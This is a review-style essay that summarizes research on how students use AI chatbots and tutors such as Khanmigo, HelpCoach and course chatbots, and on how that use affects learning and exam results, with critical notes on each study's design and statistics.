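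The design holds up well in these tests, but the size of the loss is hard to believe. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the 20% loss is close to the 17% drop in the Turkish experiment. But in standard deviations, the Turkish loss was 0.19 and the Chinese loss was 1.4, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Part of the gap arises because the Chinese figure uses each student's average over seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than single marks do. For mathematics alone, the Chinese loss is 0.84 SD, still more than four times the Turkish figure.

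The researchers suggest that such a large loss didn't alarm the county because each teacher saw only one subject, where drops of this size are fairly common, and because students didn't connect the slow decline with AI. They estimate that the county's average exam score had fallen by about 10% by June 2025. Five months after starting to use AI, students were about 25% behind in early 2023 but about 16% behind in June 2025, which may mean that students or teachers had begun to adapt. The direction of the effect is credible, but a study with direct records of chatbot use should check its size.

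### Lost time and lost practice

AI saved the students 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, a small part of the 42 to 44 hours they spent studying, including 35 in class. Their study time fell by 5% to 6%, while their exam scores fell by 20%. If every hour of study contributed equally to exam scores, the missing hours would account for only about a quarter of the loss.

An hour of homework is probably worth more than an average hour of study, however. Strömberg and colleagues cite research showing that students learn more from retrieving and using what they know, as in practice tests, than from spending the same time on other kinds of study. A student who has done no exercises on quadratic equations may also get less out of the next lesson, which builds on them. And someone who has AI do the weekend homework probably also uses it for smaller weekday tasks, which the platform's times don't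 cover.

The losses were concentrated among students who finished very quickly. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Of the students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than that. These faster students got high homework scores, about what a chatbot would get on similar problems, and very low exam scores. AI users who took between 50 and 65 minutes did about as well on exams as students without AI who took the same time, and better on homework.

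This suggests that AI did little harm to students who still put in the time. But students chose how long to spend, so the comparison is open to the selection problem. The slower users had been average students before they started, so they were unlikely to be more able, but they may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues warn that making the fast finishers spend longer on their homework might not restore what they lost.

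Reported use shows a similar pattern. Students who said they used AI for an hour a week or less lost about 5% on exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. The third of students who were strongest before AI lost 24%, compared with 16% for the weakest third. Stronger students may have lost more because they had been getting more out of the homework they stopped doing. This would fit displacement, but the study doesn't test it.

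### Questions to classmates and teachers

Students who use a chatbot may also contact their instructors less. In the Maryland survey, students who had used the chatbot were more likely than classmates who hadn't to say that they asked their instructor fewer questions about the course and sent fewer messages. Students chose whether to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect that those who used it already preferred not to write to an instructor. The finding also covers only the 15% or so who used the chatbot.

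When students ask a lecturer or classmate a question, other people can benefit too. If a student asks in class why a formula fails at zero, the rest of the class hears the reply, and the lecturer learns that last week's explanation didn't work. When two classmates are stuck on the same problem, the one who works it out first gets good practice by explaining it to the other. If a student asks ChatGPT instead, nobody else hears the reply. A course chatbot can restore some of the feedback to instructors. The Maryland instructors could see what kinds of questions their students were asking and adjust their teaching.

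Some students, though, mostly ask chatbots questions they would not otherwise have asked a person. The graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed seldom asked teaching assistants anyway, and students in the Bristol focus groups still took their harder questions to the lecturer.

Interviews can show why students stop asking people questions, but not how many questions they now ask a chatbot instead. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the number of emails, office-hour visits and class forum posts in courses with and without a chatbot. They would also have to ask students about group chats and study groups, which universities have no records of.

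A chatbot can also encourage students to seek help from other people. *Let's Chat*, a trial by Meyer, Page and colleagues in large undergraduate courses, found that messages from a chatbot raised students' final grades and made them more likely to use support such as tutoring. That chatbot didn't generate its own text, and the university used it to contact students, whereas students went to the Maryland chatbot on the course page when they had a question. The University of Maryland now tells instructors to use its chatbot as a supplement to office hours, course materials and meetings with classmates.

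## Guidance: chatbots and courses that withhold answers

Guidance means any attempt to move students from getting answers to working things out. One form is the tutoring mode that Maryland's instructors could switch on.

Guidance can come from the chatbot or from the course. When a student is stuck on a probability exercise about medical tests, a coaching chatbot asks her what share of patients has the disease. Written advice might reach her earlier, in an email suggesting that she ask the chatbot for one step at a time. A required step is a task she must do in addition to using the chatbot, such as taking notes on the chapter. If she types "I don't get it", software that helps her word questions asks, before the chatbot replies, which idea she is stuck on and whether she wants a hint or an example.

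Any of these can fail because students ignore it, or because they follow it and learn no more than they would have without it.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023 as one of the first AI tutors in American schools. It is a coaching chatbot that appears beside the website's exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it over two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who are below grade level in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight.

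In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises matched to each student's latest test scores, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without a chatbot.

This arrangement removed most of the usual reasons for ignoring a tutor. Khanmigo was free to students, the school day had time set aside for it, a teacher was in the room, and the screen offered ready-made questions to click. For the second year, the researchers matched Khanmigo messages to exercise records for 563 students. Of these, 96% messaged it at least once. But the median student messaged it on only 33% of the days they practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (An exercise session runs from the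 start of one exercise to the start of the next.)

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest group of messages is hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" when Khanmigo asks for an area has put in little effort but has done what the tutor asked. The share of messages that show a student working on the mathematics is therefore somewhere between 14.5% and 54%. Other messages are easier to interpret. One student asked for the answer, got a question about rows and columns instead, and replied that there was no point doing the problem again after getting it wrong.

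The 17% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often students needed help. A student who makes a careless subtraction error can find it without a tutor, and Khan Academy has videos for those who want an explanation. The records don't show how many mistakes were careless ones.

Students in the grades with Khanmigo learned slightly more mathematics than the others, by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 SD in the second. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, about 40% of the sample by the last term. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who took part throughout the second year. They had also named the state's annual mathematics test in advance as a main outcome, but its results are not yet available.

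Khan Academy practice alone could explain the whole gain. An earlier study of the website without Khanmigo estimated 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Students in the Tennessee trial practiced for 10.8 hours in the second year, so without any AI they could have expected to gain

$$10.8 \times 0.0047 \approx 0.05 \quad \text{to} \quad 10.8 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.09 \text{ SD}$$

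The measured gain of 0.08 SD is within that range. Among the students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week scored higher, but the number of chats made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Students weren't randomly assigned to chat more or less, so this comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would give every grade the same exercises and turn on Khanmigo for half of them.

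The program was still good value at about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars.

### Minutes a week

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. The SCALE Initiative's *Study* summarizes two randomized trials by researchers at Stanford University, with about 350 elementary-school pupils in total. One school district set aside time in an after-school program, and the other did so in class. Pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week.

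The researchers randomly assigned pupils to work alone or with a person who encouraged them and helped with technical problems. In the after-school program this was a member of staff, and in class it was a middle-school student who read well. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, an article from an education news site, gives the average time per week:

| Setting | Working alone | With a helper |
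|---|---|---|
| After school | About 2 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| In class | Just over 5 minutes | Almost 10 minutes |

Among pupils assigned to work alone, nearly four in ten in the after-school program and almost half in class never opened the tutor. Those who used it were more often already strong pupils. On average, they used it in only four or five weeks of a program that lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

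Reading scores were about the same with and without a helper. This result is weak evidence about the tutor itself, because both groups had it and neither came near the 30 minutes a week that its maker recommends. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Carly Robinson, the lead author, told Chalkbeat. The researchers also don't know why pupils used the tutor so little. Some may have found it dull, or their teachers may have used the time for something else, in which case the low use wasn't the pupils' choice.

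Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, once expected its conversational tutor, Khanmigo, to revolutionize education, but has since acknowledged that students didn't engage with it much. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the organization's leadership described it as "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to think of questions to ask it. In 2026 Khan Academy redesigned its exercises so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

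### The same chatbot with and without guidance

To test whether guidance helps students who use a chatbot, researchers must give two groups the same tool and guide only one of them. Contractor and Reyes describe six experiments as having this design. One is the Turkish trial, where a coaching chatbot avoided the harm caused by a plain one. In the other five, Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, advised econometrics students by email. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, gave written advice to some of the Nottingham students learning Esperanto. Bassner and colleagues compared a coaching chatbot with ChatGPT, Hou and colleagues gave students a structured sequence of prompts, and Kreijkes and colleagues had school students take notes.

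| Experiment | Students | Guidance | Difference guidance made on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 95 undergraduates new to construction engineering | Structured prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | 289 econometrics students in Chile | Three emails | +0.21 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Secondary students reading texts | Required notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 programming students in Munich | Hints instead of answers | About −0.06 SD |
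| Franco and colleagues | 572 students in Nottingham | Brief written advice | About −0.16 SD |

The last two figures are the guided chatbot's effect minus the unguided chatbot's effect. Neither experiment found a gain from guidance. The student numbers for Hou, Bassner and Franco include groups without AI, so the comparisons involve fewer students than the table lists. With about 32 students in each of Hou's three groups, the data are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3 SD.

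Gallegos's experiment is the most informative about ordinary courses, because students had a real exam to pass. Gallegos built a chatbot inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of materials for a required econometrics course at a selective Chilean university. All students could open it, but before the midterm a random third received three messages introducing it and showing how to use it to prepare for the exam. The messages raised the share of students who had used the chatbot by 11 percentage points but did not raise midterm marks.

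Before the final exam, Gallegos drew new groups, and half the students received three emails about how to use the chatbot. The emails told students to have the chatbot reason step by step like a tutor, gave them prompts for producing practice questions and feedback, and urged them to verify its answers. These students scored 0.21 SD higher on the final and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass it. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning. The emails had no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

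The midterm result makes it less likely that students simply studied harder because the course had written to them. But the emails raised the share of students who said they used the chatbot like a tutor by only 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from those additional students, each would have had to improve by about 2 SD (0.21 / 0.10), which is implausible. Either the emails also helped students in other ways, perhaps by getting them to do practice questions, or the estimate of 0.21 is too high. The chatbot kept no record of individual use, so nobody can check. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, a post by a research network that runs randomized trials on social policy, warns that the result may not carry over to other subjects or kinds of student.

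In Munich, beginners did a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with a coaching chatbot called Iris, or without AI. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes Iris as giving relevant hints without revealing answers. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but on an unaided test afterwards, neither had learned more than the group without AI (−0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT). Because Iris and ChatGPT are different chatbots, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of guidance.

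Withholding answers can prevent harm to learning only where giving answers would cause it, as the plain chatbot did in Turkey. In Munich, ChatGPT did no measurable harm, so Iris had none to prevent. To do better than students without a chatbot, guided students probably need to do extra work that teaches them something. All three experiments in the table that found gains gave students such work, in the form of notes, practice questions or a sequence of prompts. With so few experiments, this pattern could be a coincidence.

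It also raises the possibility that students learned mainly from the extra work and the chatbot added little. Taking notes is a good way to study a text with or without AI. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a group that does the extra work without a chatbot.

In the Nottingham study, the advice reduced how often students pasted questions into ChatGPT but did not raise their exam scores. They had only about 20 minutes to practice, which may be too short for better habits to raise scores. Franco and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of AI went mainly to students who were already advantaged, so some of those students could gain even when the average effect is near zero.

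Students may learn less if they have to wait for the chatbot. In the Berlin experiment, students who had the chatbot from the start gained 0.34 SD, while those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained 0.13 SD, which could be due to chance.

Some larger trials can't isolate the effect of guidance. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, each professor first wrote a proposal explaining how they planned to use AI and how it might affect learning. The trial tested each professor's whole design, so its gains can't be credited to guidance in particular. The analysis of learning covers 4,768 students and includes only assessments with verifiable procedures for keeping AI out, a rule the researchers added after discovering that students had used AI on some of the other assessments.

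### Help in wording the question

Classroom logs support Khan Academy's complaint that students struggle to ask good questions. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that 44 undergraduates in a web programming course asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.4-mini. They called a question specific if it named both the knowledge the student needed and the kind of help wanted, such as an example or a hint. For example, "Show me an example of linking a text box to a variable" is specific but "How do I do this?" is not. Fewer than 25% of the questions were specific, and students tended to overestimate how specific theirs were.

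The researchers then built HelpCoach, an add-on that checks each question before the chatbot receives it. If the question is too vague, HelpCoach prompts the student to revise it with a template that lists relevant concepts and kinds of help, some based on the student's code and earlier messages. It intervenes less as the student's first drafts improve.

The study tested HelpCoach on 40 college students learning web programming. All 40 received training in asking good questions, then half worked with HelpCoach while the rest used only the chatbot. The HelpCoach group asked a higher share of specific questions, even counting only first drafts. A week later, they also remembered more, by 1.1 SD.

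This effect is far larger than most in education, and with 20 students per group the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 SD. The template may also have helped students regardless of how good their questions were, because it repeatedly showed them a list of the concepts in the task, which the other group never saw. Giving both groups the list, but asking only one to word its questions with it, would show which part mattered.

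### Six rules in a statistics course

In *Beyond Access*, a study at the University of Tehran, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to teach good chatbot use through training alone. They ran a four-week summer course in probability and statistics for engineering undergraduates. One group practiced without a chatbot, a second freely used one running on GPT-4o mini, and a third used the same chatbot after a slide presentation on good and bad prompts, with weekly reminders. The researchers balanced the groups by hand on the first week's scores instead of assigning students at random.

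The guided students were trained to put reasoning before answers, ask for explanations of concepts, request hints one step at a time, quiz themselves, check what the chatbot told them, and use it ethically. Three raters read the conversations and counted how many of these six rules each student followed. Guided students followed an average of 3.2, and students who could use the chatbot freely followed 2.4. Students in both groups often asked for explanations of concepts, but few in either group used the chatbot to quiz themselves, which took the most effort.

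The guided group did best on the quizzes and the final exam, which students took without any help. On the last quiz, they averaged 73 out of 100, against 57 for unrestricted users and 50 for students without a chatbot. On the final exam two weeks later, the guided group averaged 70 and the other two groups 56. Unrestricted users did best on the last practice assignment, with 66 against about 52 for both other groups, though that difference could be due to chance.

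These results are weak evidence that the training worked. Of the 57 students enrolled, 37 remained in the analysis, so each group had only 12 or 13 and the exam differences could be due to chance. Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers also moved four students between the two chatbot groups according to how they had behaved. The "guided" group therefore includes students who chose to work carefully and who might have done well without any training. Amanlou and colleagues accordingly treat the link between guidance and scores as an association.

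### Poor design or students' aims

Students may ignore a coaching chatbot because it is badly designed, which a better design would fix. They may also ignore it because they want something it doesn't offer, and then a better design would help only the students who already want to learn from it.

Several findings support the design explanation. Most students' questions are too vague to get well-targeted help, and HelpCoach improved them. Pupils in class spent nearly twice as long with the reading tutor when an older student sat with them. *Self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning*, which Contractor and Reyes also cite, compared two versions of a 12-week chess program. One delivered AI tips automatically at key moments, and the other also let learners ask for tips whenever they liked. Judging by its title, leaving learners to decide when to ask may be part of the problem.

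But a small test within the Tennessee trial goes against the simplest version of this explanation. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened by itself soon after the page loaded. The message records contain no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, either in general or after mistakes, so the extra click was not what had stopped them. The larger redesign came too late for the trial to test.

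Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on motivation. Asking a tutor about a mistake costs a student effort now, while the benefit is distant and uncertain, particularly when it concerns one error on one problem. Contractor and Reyes formalize a similar choice for a student who has an essay to write. In their model, she has AI write it if

$$\omega_Q \bar{Q} + v \;\geq\; \omega_K \,\Delta K + R$$

The left side is what she gains by delegating, where $\bar{Q}$ is the quality of the AI's essay, $\omega_Q$ is how much she values each point of quality, and $v$ is the value of the time she saves. The right side is what she gives up, where $\Delta K$ is the extra knowledge she would gain by writing the essay herself, $\omega_K$ is how much she values each unit of knowledge, and $R$ is the reward for her own essay minus the extra effort it takes.

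Suppose a student values the AI's essay at 8 and the time it saves her at 1, so delegating is worth 9 to her. Writing the essay herself would give her 3 units of knowledge and an essay worth 5 after subtracting the effort. If she values each unit of knowledge at 2, writing is worth 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, so she writes. If she values each unit at 1, writing is worth only 8, so she delegates.

A chatbot that refuses to write essays lowers $\bar{Q}$ only for students who have no other chatbot, and most students have another. Better tutoring raises $\Delta K$, because students who do the work learn more from it, but this hardly matters to students who care little about learning ($\omega_K$ close to zero). The model predicts that guidance will work best for students who care about learning or who face an exam that makes them care.

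The experiments partly fit that prediction. Gallegos's students had to pass econometrics to continue to the master's stage of their degree, and three emails were enough to raise their scores. The Tennessee students were in remedial sessions they had not chosen, and many wrote as little as Khanmigo would accept. However, the two groups also differed in age, subject and tool, and in Nottingham, paying students for exam performance didn't make the written advice effective.

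Schools can require students to use an AI tutor, but the one small experiment on this provides little evidence that the requirement teaches them much. In a single class in the same Tennessee district, researchers randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the estimated effects on a short test a week later were small, positive and imprecise.

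Khan Academy's redesign, in which Khanmigo starts the conversation, could help show which of the two explanations is right. If students were silent because they didn't know how to begin, they should now ask more questions and share more of their reasoning. If they mainly wanted to finish the exercise, they will mostly give more one-word answers.

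## Adaptation: how students' use changes

Guidance matters less if students work out for themselves how to study with a chatbot. Adaptation is a lasting change in use that comes from experience with the chatbot. For example, a student might paste in every exercise, do badly on a test, and from then on ask only for hints. Researchers look for adaptation within one session, over a term, or between successive years' students in a course. Because each year's students are different people, a comparison between years can show that chatbot use in the course has changed, but not that any one student has adapted.

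Four other things can leave the same traces in the records.

| Rival explanation | What the records show | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Use is high while the tool is new, then falls | Keep measuring after the first term |
| Deadlines | Use rises before work is due and falls afterwards | Compare weeks with similar work |
| Better models | Students ask differently because the replies differ | Keep the model the same |
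| Drop-out | The averages change because some students stop | Follow the same students throughout |

Of the reasons a class average can change, drop-out is the easiest to overlook. Suppose five students ask for answers in 80% of their messages and five others in 20%, and all ten write equally often. The class average is 50%. If the first five stop using the chatbot in October, the November average is 20%, although the remaining students have not changed how they use it.

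### Three year groups in a Python course

At Kyushu University in Japan, Ma and colleagues compared the 248 students who took an introductory Python course in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The teaching stayed much the same, with 14 lessons, 57 exercises and an optional chatbot that logged every conversation. Students sent it an average of 3.05 requests a week in 2023, 4.68 in 2024 and 4.75 in 2025. Each year, requests peaked in the weeks with the hardest topics.

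The kinds of requests students made changed more than the number of requests. Requests for help writing code fell from 43% of categorized messages in 2023 to 8% in 2024, then rose to 17% in 2025. Over the same years, requests to check code rose from 8% to 52%, then fell to 23%. Requests to explain an error message made up 7% in 2023 and 36% in 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a move from having the chatbot write code to working with it in cycles of checking and fixing.

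The 2023 figures probably rest on very few messages. The paper describes a sample of 2,782, drawn proportionally from each year. But the 2023 shares are all exact multiples of 1/75 (32/75 is 42.67%, 6/75 is 8.00% and 5/75 is 6.67%), which suggests a total of 75. The shares for 2024 and 2025 fit totals of 178 and 434. With 75 messages, the true figure behind the 43% could be anywhere from about 32% to 54%. The fall to 8% is too large for ordinary sampling error, but a few students could have sent many of the 75 messages.

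The chatbot also changed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), who analyze the same logs in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, report that it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023 and on GPT-4 and GPT-4o later. Students may ask more follow-up questions when the replies are better. The researchers judged 100% of the sampled replies correct in 2023 and 96% in 2025, which doesn't show an improvement. But the 2025 students sent far more error messages, which the chatbot answered less reliably than questions about concepts, so the ratings aren't a fair comparison of the models.

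Students may also have sent some requests to chatbots that the university didn't log, since by 2025, 92% already used AI when the course began.

Students who ask for a check are not necessarily doing more of the work themselves. In the 2025 analysis, 66% of replies to requests to check code contained the complete solution, compared with 24% of replies to questions about how to implement something, though most of the other implementation replies gave example code. At those rates, the two kinds of request together would produce about 15 complete solutions per 100 messages with the 2023 mix of requests, and about 37 with the 2024 mix. Some of these solutions must have been the student's own program with a small correction. Still, students who moved from "how do I write this?" to "is this right?" may have received more finished code than before.

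### The order of requests

Shares of messages don't show what students do next, so Ma and colleagues also mapped the order of requests with a method that Saqr, Kaliisa and colleagues (2024) present in *Transition Network Analysis*. Each type of message is a point in a diagram. An arrow from one point to another carries the probability that a message of the first type leads to one of the second:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

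Here $n_{ij}$ counts how often type $j$ came directly after type $i$, and the sum counts all messages that came directly after type $i$. Suppose students followed up 20 requests to check code with 10 further requests to check code, 6 error messages and 4 requests for code. The arrows then have the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first loops back to the point where it starts. The method assumes that the next message depends only on the current one, not on anything earlier in the conversation.

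The 2023 diagram has few strong arrows. In 2024, checking came to link writing, correcting and explaining code, and the 2025 diagram is the most connected. Ma and colleagues conclude that students progressed from single questions to longer, more varied work with the chatbot. But a diagram also gains arrows when it contains more data. Ten types of message allow 100 possible arrows, and 75 messages can't produce them all, even if students behave the same way as in a year with 434 messages. Saqr and colleagues recommend resampling the data many times and keeping only the arrows that reappear, which matters particularly when years differ this much in size.

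*AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how students used the chatbot on individual exercises in the 2024 and 2025 courses. (SRL stands for self-regulated learning.) The 71 students in the analysis sent 3,649 messages, 1,290 of them about a particular exercise and sent during the exercise period. The researchers grouped these 1,290 into 635 sessions, each covering one student's work on one exercise. Even though these years had the most connected diagrams, 53% of the sessions consisted of a single message. Two thirds of the messages were about debugging, and under 2% asked the chatbot to explain or improve working code.

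In 80 sessions, students sent at least three debugging requests in a row. One student, who had to print a sentence with quotation marks around a word, kept sending the chatbot code with a misplaced mark or an extra space. The student failed six times and passed on the seventh, without asking how Python handles quotation marks inside text. The 80 sessions averaged 11.9 submissions, compared with 4.8 for sessions with a single message, and the difference held for both easy and hard exercises. Average scores were almost the same, at 4.49 and 4.34 out of 5, because students could resubmit until their code passed.

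The study describes paths through an exercise but doesn't test whether they changed over the term. It also leaves out the 95 students who sent fewer than five messages, some of whom may have tried the chatbot and given up.

### Deadlines and curiosity

Much of the change in students' use over a term follows the course calendar. Researchers in Hungary have run a course chatbot at 13 universities since autumn 2023, with more than 2,000 students. *Rethinking University Learning* (Szabó, Németh and Tátrai) combines the chatbot's logs with classroom observation and focus groups. In anthropology courses, most questions came in the weeks before essays were due. In statistics courses, students spread their questions more evenly and mostly checked formulas, definitions and steps in a solution. Some students in the focus groups said they used the chatbot intensively only when writing essays. This explains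 the late surge in anthropology more simply than growing reliance, which the logs alone might suggest.

In one assignment, graduate nursing students could interview a chatbot that played a patient, and they opened it mainly around the due dates (University of Iowa, 2026). Their instructor, Heather Dunn, was surprised by how little they used it spontaneously, although they asked to repeat the assignment.

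The novelty effect is easier to see in small classes. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025) gave two Dutch classes a coaching chatbot. In the class of 19 that received no advice on using it, students sent fewer messages after the first weeks and went back to asking their teacher. The share of messages asking for solutions gradually fell, but students sent so few messages by the end that this is weak evidence of better habits.

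In the other class, of 18 students, the share of requests for solutions was rising until the researchers intervened halfway through the course. They discussed with the class how asking to understand differs from asking for a solution, then went through each student's own questions with them. Requests for solutions fell, but the average exam grade rose only from 7.28 to 7.56, which could be due to chance. One student went from asking mostly for solutions to mostly for explanations, but their grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers suspect that better questions couldn't make up for gaps in what the student already knew.

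Novelty can't easily explain all the measured benefits. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) finds an average effect on knowledge and skills of about 1.0 SD in studies longer than eight weeks, and 0.4 SD in those of one to four weeks. If novelty produced the gains, they should shrink with time. But the long and short studies tested different programs on different students, and schools may end unsuccessful programs sooner, which could raise the average in longer studies.

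Surveys repeated over a term lose respondents. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) surveyed students in three data science courses at Drexel University in Philadelphia four times in ten weeks. Reported use rose, but students' ratings of what AI did for their learning fell from 0.67 in week 3 to 0.47 at the end, on a scale from −1 (it only gets the task done) to +2 (it deepens understanding). Students may have become more realistic, or different students may have replied. The surveys were anonymous, so An and Wang couldn't follow individuals, and the number of answers fell from 48 in the first week to 14 for some questions in the last.

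### Three midterms

The best evidence that students adjust on their own comes from a third-year research-methods course at the University of British Columbia. Each week, its 68 students read a paper, summarized it and proposed discussion points. They could use any chatbot if they reported their prompts and its responses. On three midterm exams, they did the same kind of task in class without help. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026), in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, compared students who had reported using a chatbot before each exam with those who had not.

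| Exam | No reported use | Reported use | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm 1 | 79.6 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 0.016 |
| Midterm 2 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 4.1 | 0.133 |
| Midterm 3 | 82.2 | 80.5 | 1.8 | 0.499 |

Over the term, the students who used a chatbot gained about 9 points and the others about 3. Sixteen of the 23 users were light users, who used a chatbot for at most a third of their assignments. On average, three of these 16 used one on any given assignment before the first midterm, and only one did after the second. Park and colleagues conclude that most students learned to "calibrate" their use once they had seen its effects in the exams.

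The light users' change in habits seems too small to explain so large a gain, since most of them had rarely used a chatbot before. A simpler possibility is that everyone practiced the same kind of exam three times, and this helped the students who started lowest the most. The researchers also tested the gap on each exam separately, but not whether it had shrunk. Between the first two midterms, the gap narrowed only because the non-users' average fell by about 5 points, while the users' average hardly changed.

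The claim has less support among the seven heavy users, who used a chatbot for at least half of their assignments. They stayed 7 to 8 points behind the light users on all three exams, and two of them used chatbots more over the term. After the first midterm, one began having a chatbot summarize the papers, and scored 65%, 48% and 38% on the three exams. Another heavy user asked for many kinds of help but never for a complete answer, and scored 69%, 72% and 79%. With so few students, these cases only illustrate what can happen.

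Students may also have hidden some use. Only 34% reported any, which is low compared with the surveys of undergraduates in Vermont and Britain. Park and colleagues doubt that many students hid their use, since reporting it carried no penalty. If some did, the table compares students who reported use with a group that includes both non-users and students who hid their use.

### One mathematics lesson

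Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, looked for changes in how students sought help over about half an hour. In three German schools, 112 students aged 14 or 15 took a short test on using mathematics to describe real situations, prepared for a second test with a general chatbot running on Mistral Large 3, and then took the second test without the chatbot. While preparing, they had worked examples but no set problem, so they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

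The researchers sorted requests into those aimed at understanding (explanations of ideas and methods) and those aimed at closing the question (answers and checks). They then measured how each student's balance shifted between the first and second half of the session:

$$\Delta = (U_{\text{late}} - C_{\text{late}}) - (U_{\text{early}} - C_{\text{early}})$$

$U$ is the share of requests aimed at understanding, and $C$ is the share aimed at closing the question. A student who makes three of four early requests to understand but only one of four later ones scores (0.25 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 0.25) = −1. The average score was −0.20, so the share of requests aimed at understanding fell by about 10 percentage points during the session.

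Students who moved in the other direction did better afterwards. Among 89 students with complete data, a score one standard deviation higher for this shift was associated with a second-test result 0.29 SD higher, or about 8 points out of 100, after controlling for first-test results. The overall mix of requests, the length of the session and the time students spent reading replies together added almost nothing to the prediction. The goals students chose before starting, such as understanding concepts or solving problems, matched their later requests about as often as would be expected by chance.

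The average drift toward asking for answers and checks may have little to do with habits, since it makes sense to ask for an explanation first and check an answer later. Every student also had to send at least six relevant messages, and "is this right?" is an easy way to reach six. The link with test results may run in either direction, because a student who is following the material can ask better questions as the session goes on. The measure is also rough. Students averaged about eight messages, so a single request could change a score considerably.

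### Do students learn good use by themselves?

Some evidence supports the claim that students adapt how they use chatbots. Kyushu's later students asked for code less often than the first year group, and the Canadian users caught up on the exams. In the German lesson, students did slightly more planning and checking of their own understanding as it went on, though this had no detectable link with their results.

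But habits often persist or get worse. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed course-chatbot logs from 200 classes at ten institutions, with 11,406 enrollments. The logs came from the second semester after the launch, when the novelty should have worn off. About 10% of conversations were "shallow", with a lot of copying and pasting. Students who had such conversations tended to keep having them, while those who engaged more deeply varied their approach.

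Students may also be getting better at using chatbots to finish sooner. In the mathematics-platform logs analyzed in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the time college students spent on problems that AI can easily solve fell by 2.8% a quarter after ChatGPT's release, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3% among high-school students and did not detectably fall among fifth-graders. The drop among college students disappeared when someone supervised the work, so they had not simply become faster at mathematics. Better chatbots may have driven part of the trend by making it more attractive to hand over the work. In the Chinese county, losses on entrance exams also grew over about two years of AI use.

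In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), humanities and social science students who had used AI for more than three years reported clearly greater gains in creativity, independent thinking and motivation than those who had used it for one to three years. But the study compares different students at one point in time. Those who found AI unhelpful may have stopped using it before their third year, leaving mostly satisfied students in the long-term group.

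The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some students adjust when they soon see how their habits hurt them. The Canadian course suited this kind of adjustment because its exams came early and had students repeat the weekly task without help. Park and colleagues expect students to need more guidance where the link between homework and exams is less obvious.

### What level grades can hide

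Grades at Kyushu stayed about level while students' use of the chatbot changed a lot. The grade comparison includes a class of 39 students taught in early 2023, before AI use had spread.

| | Before AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average assignment score | 96.50 | 96.28 | 98.18 | 98.43 |
| Average final grade | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.04 | 4.30 |

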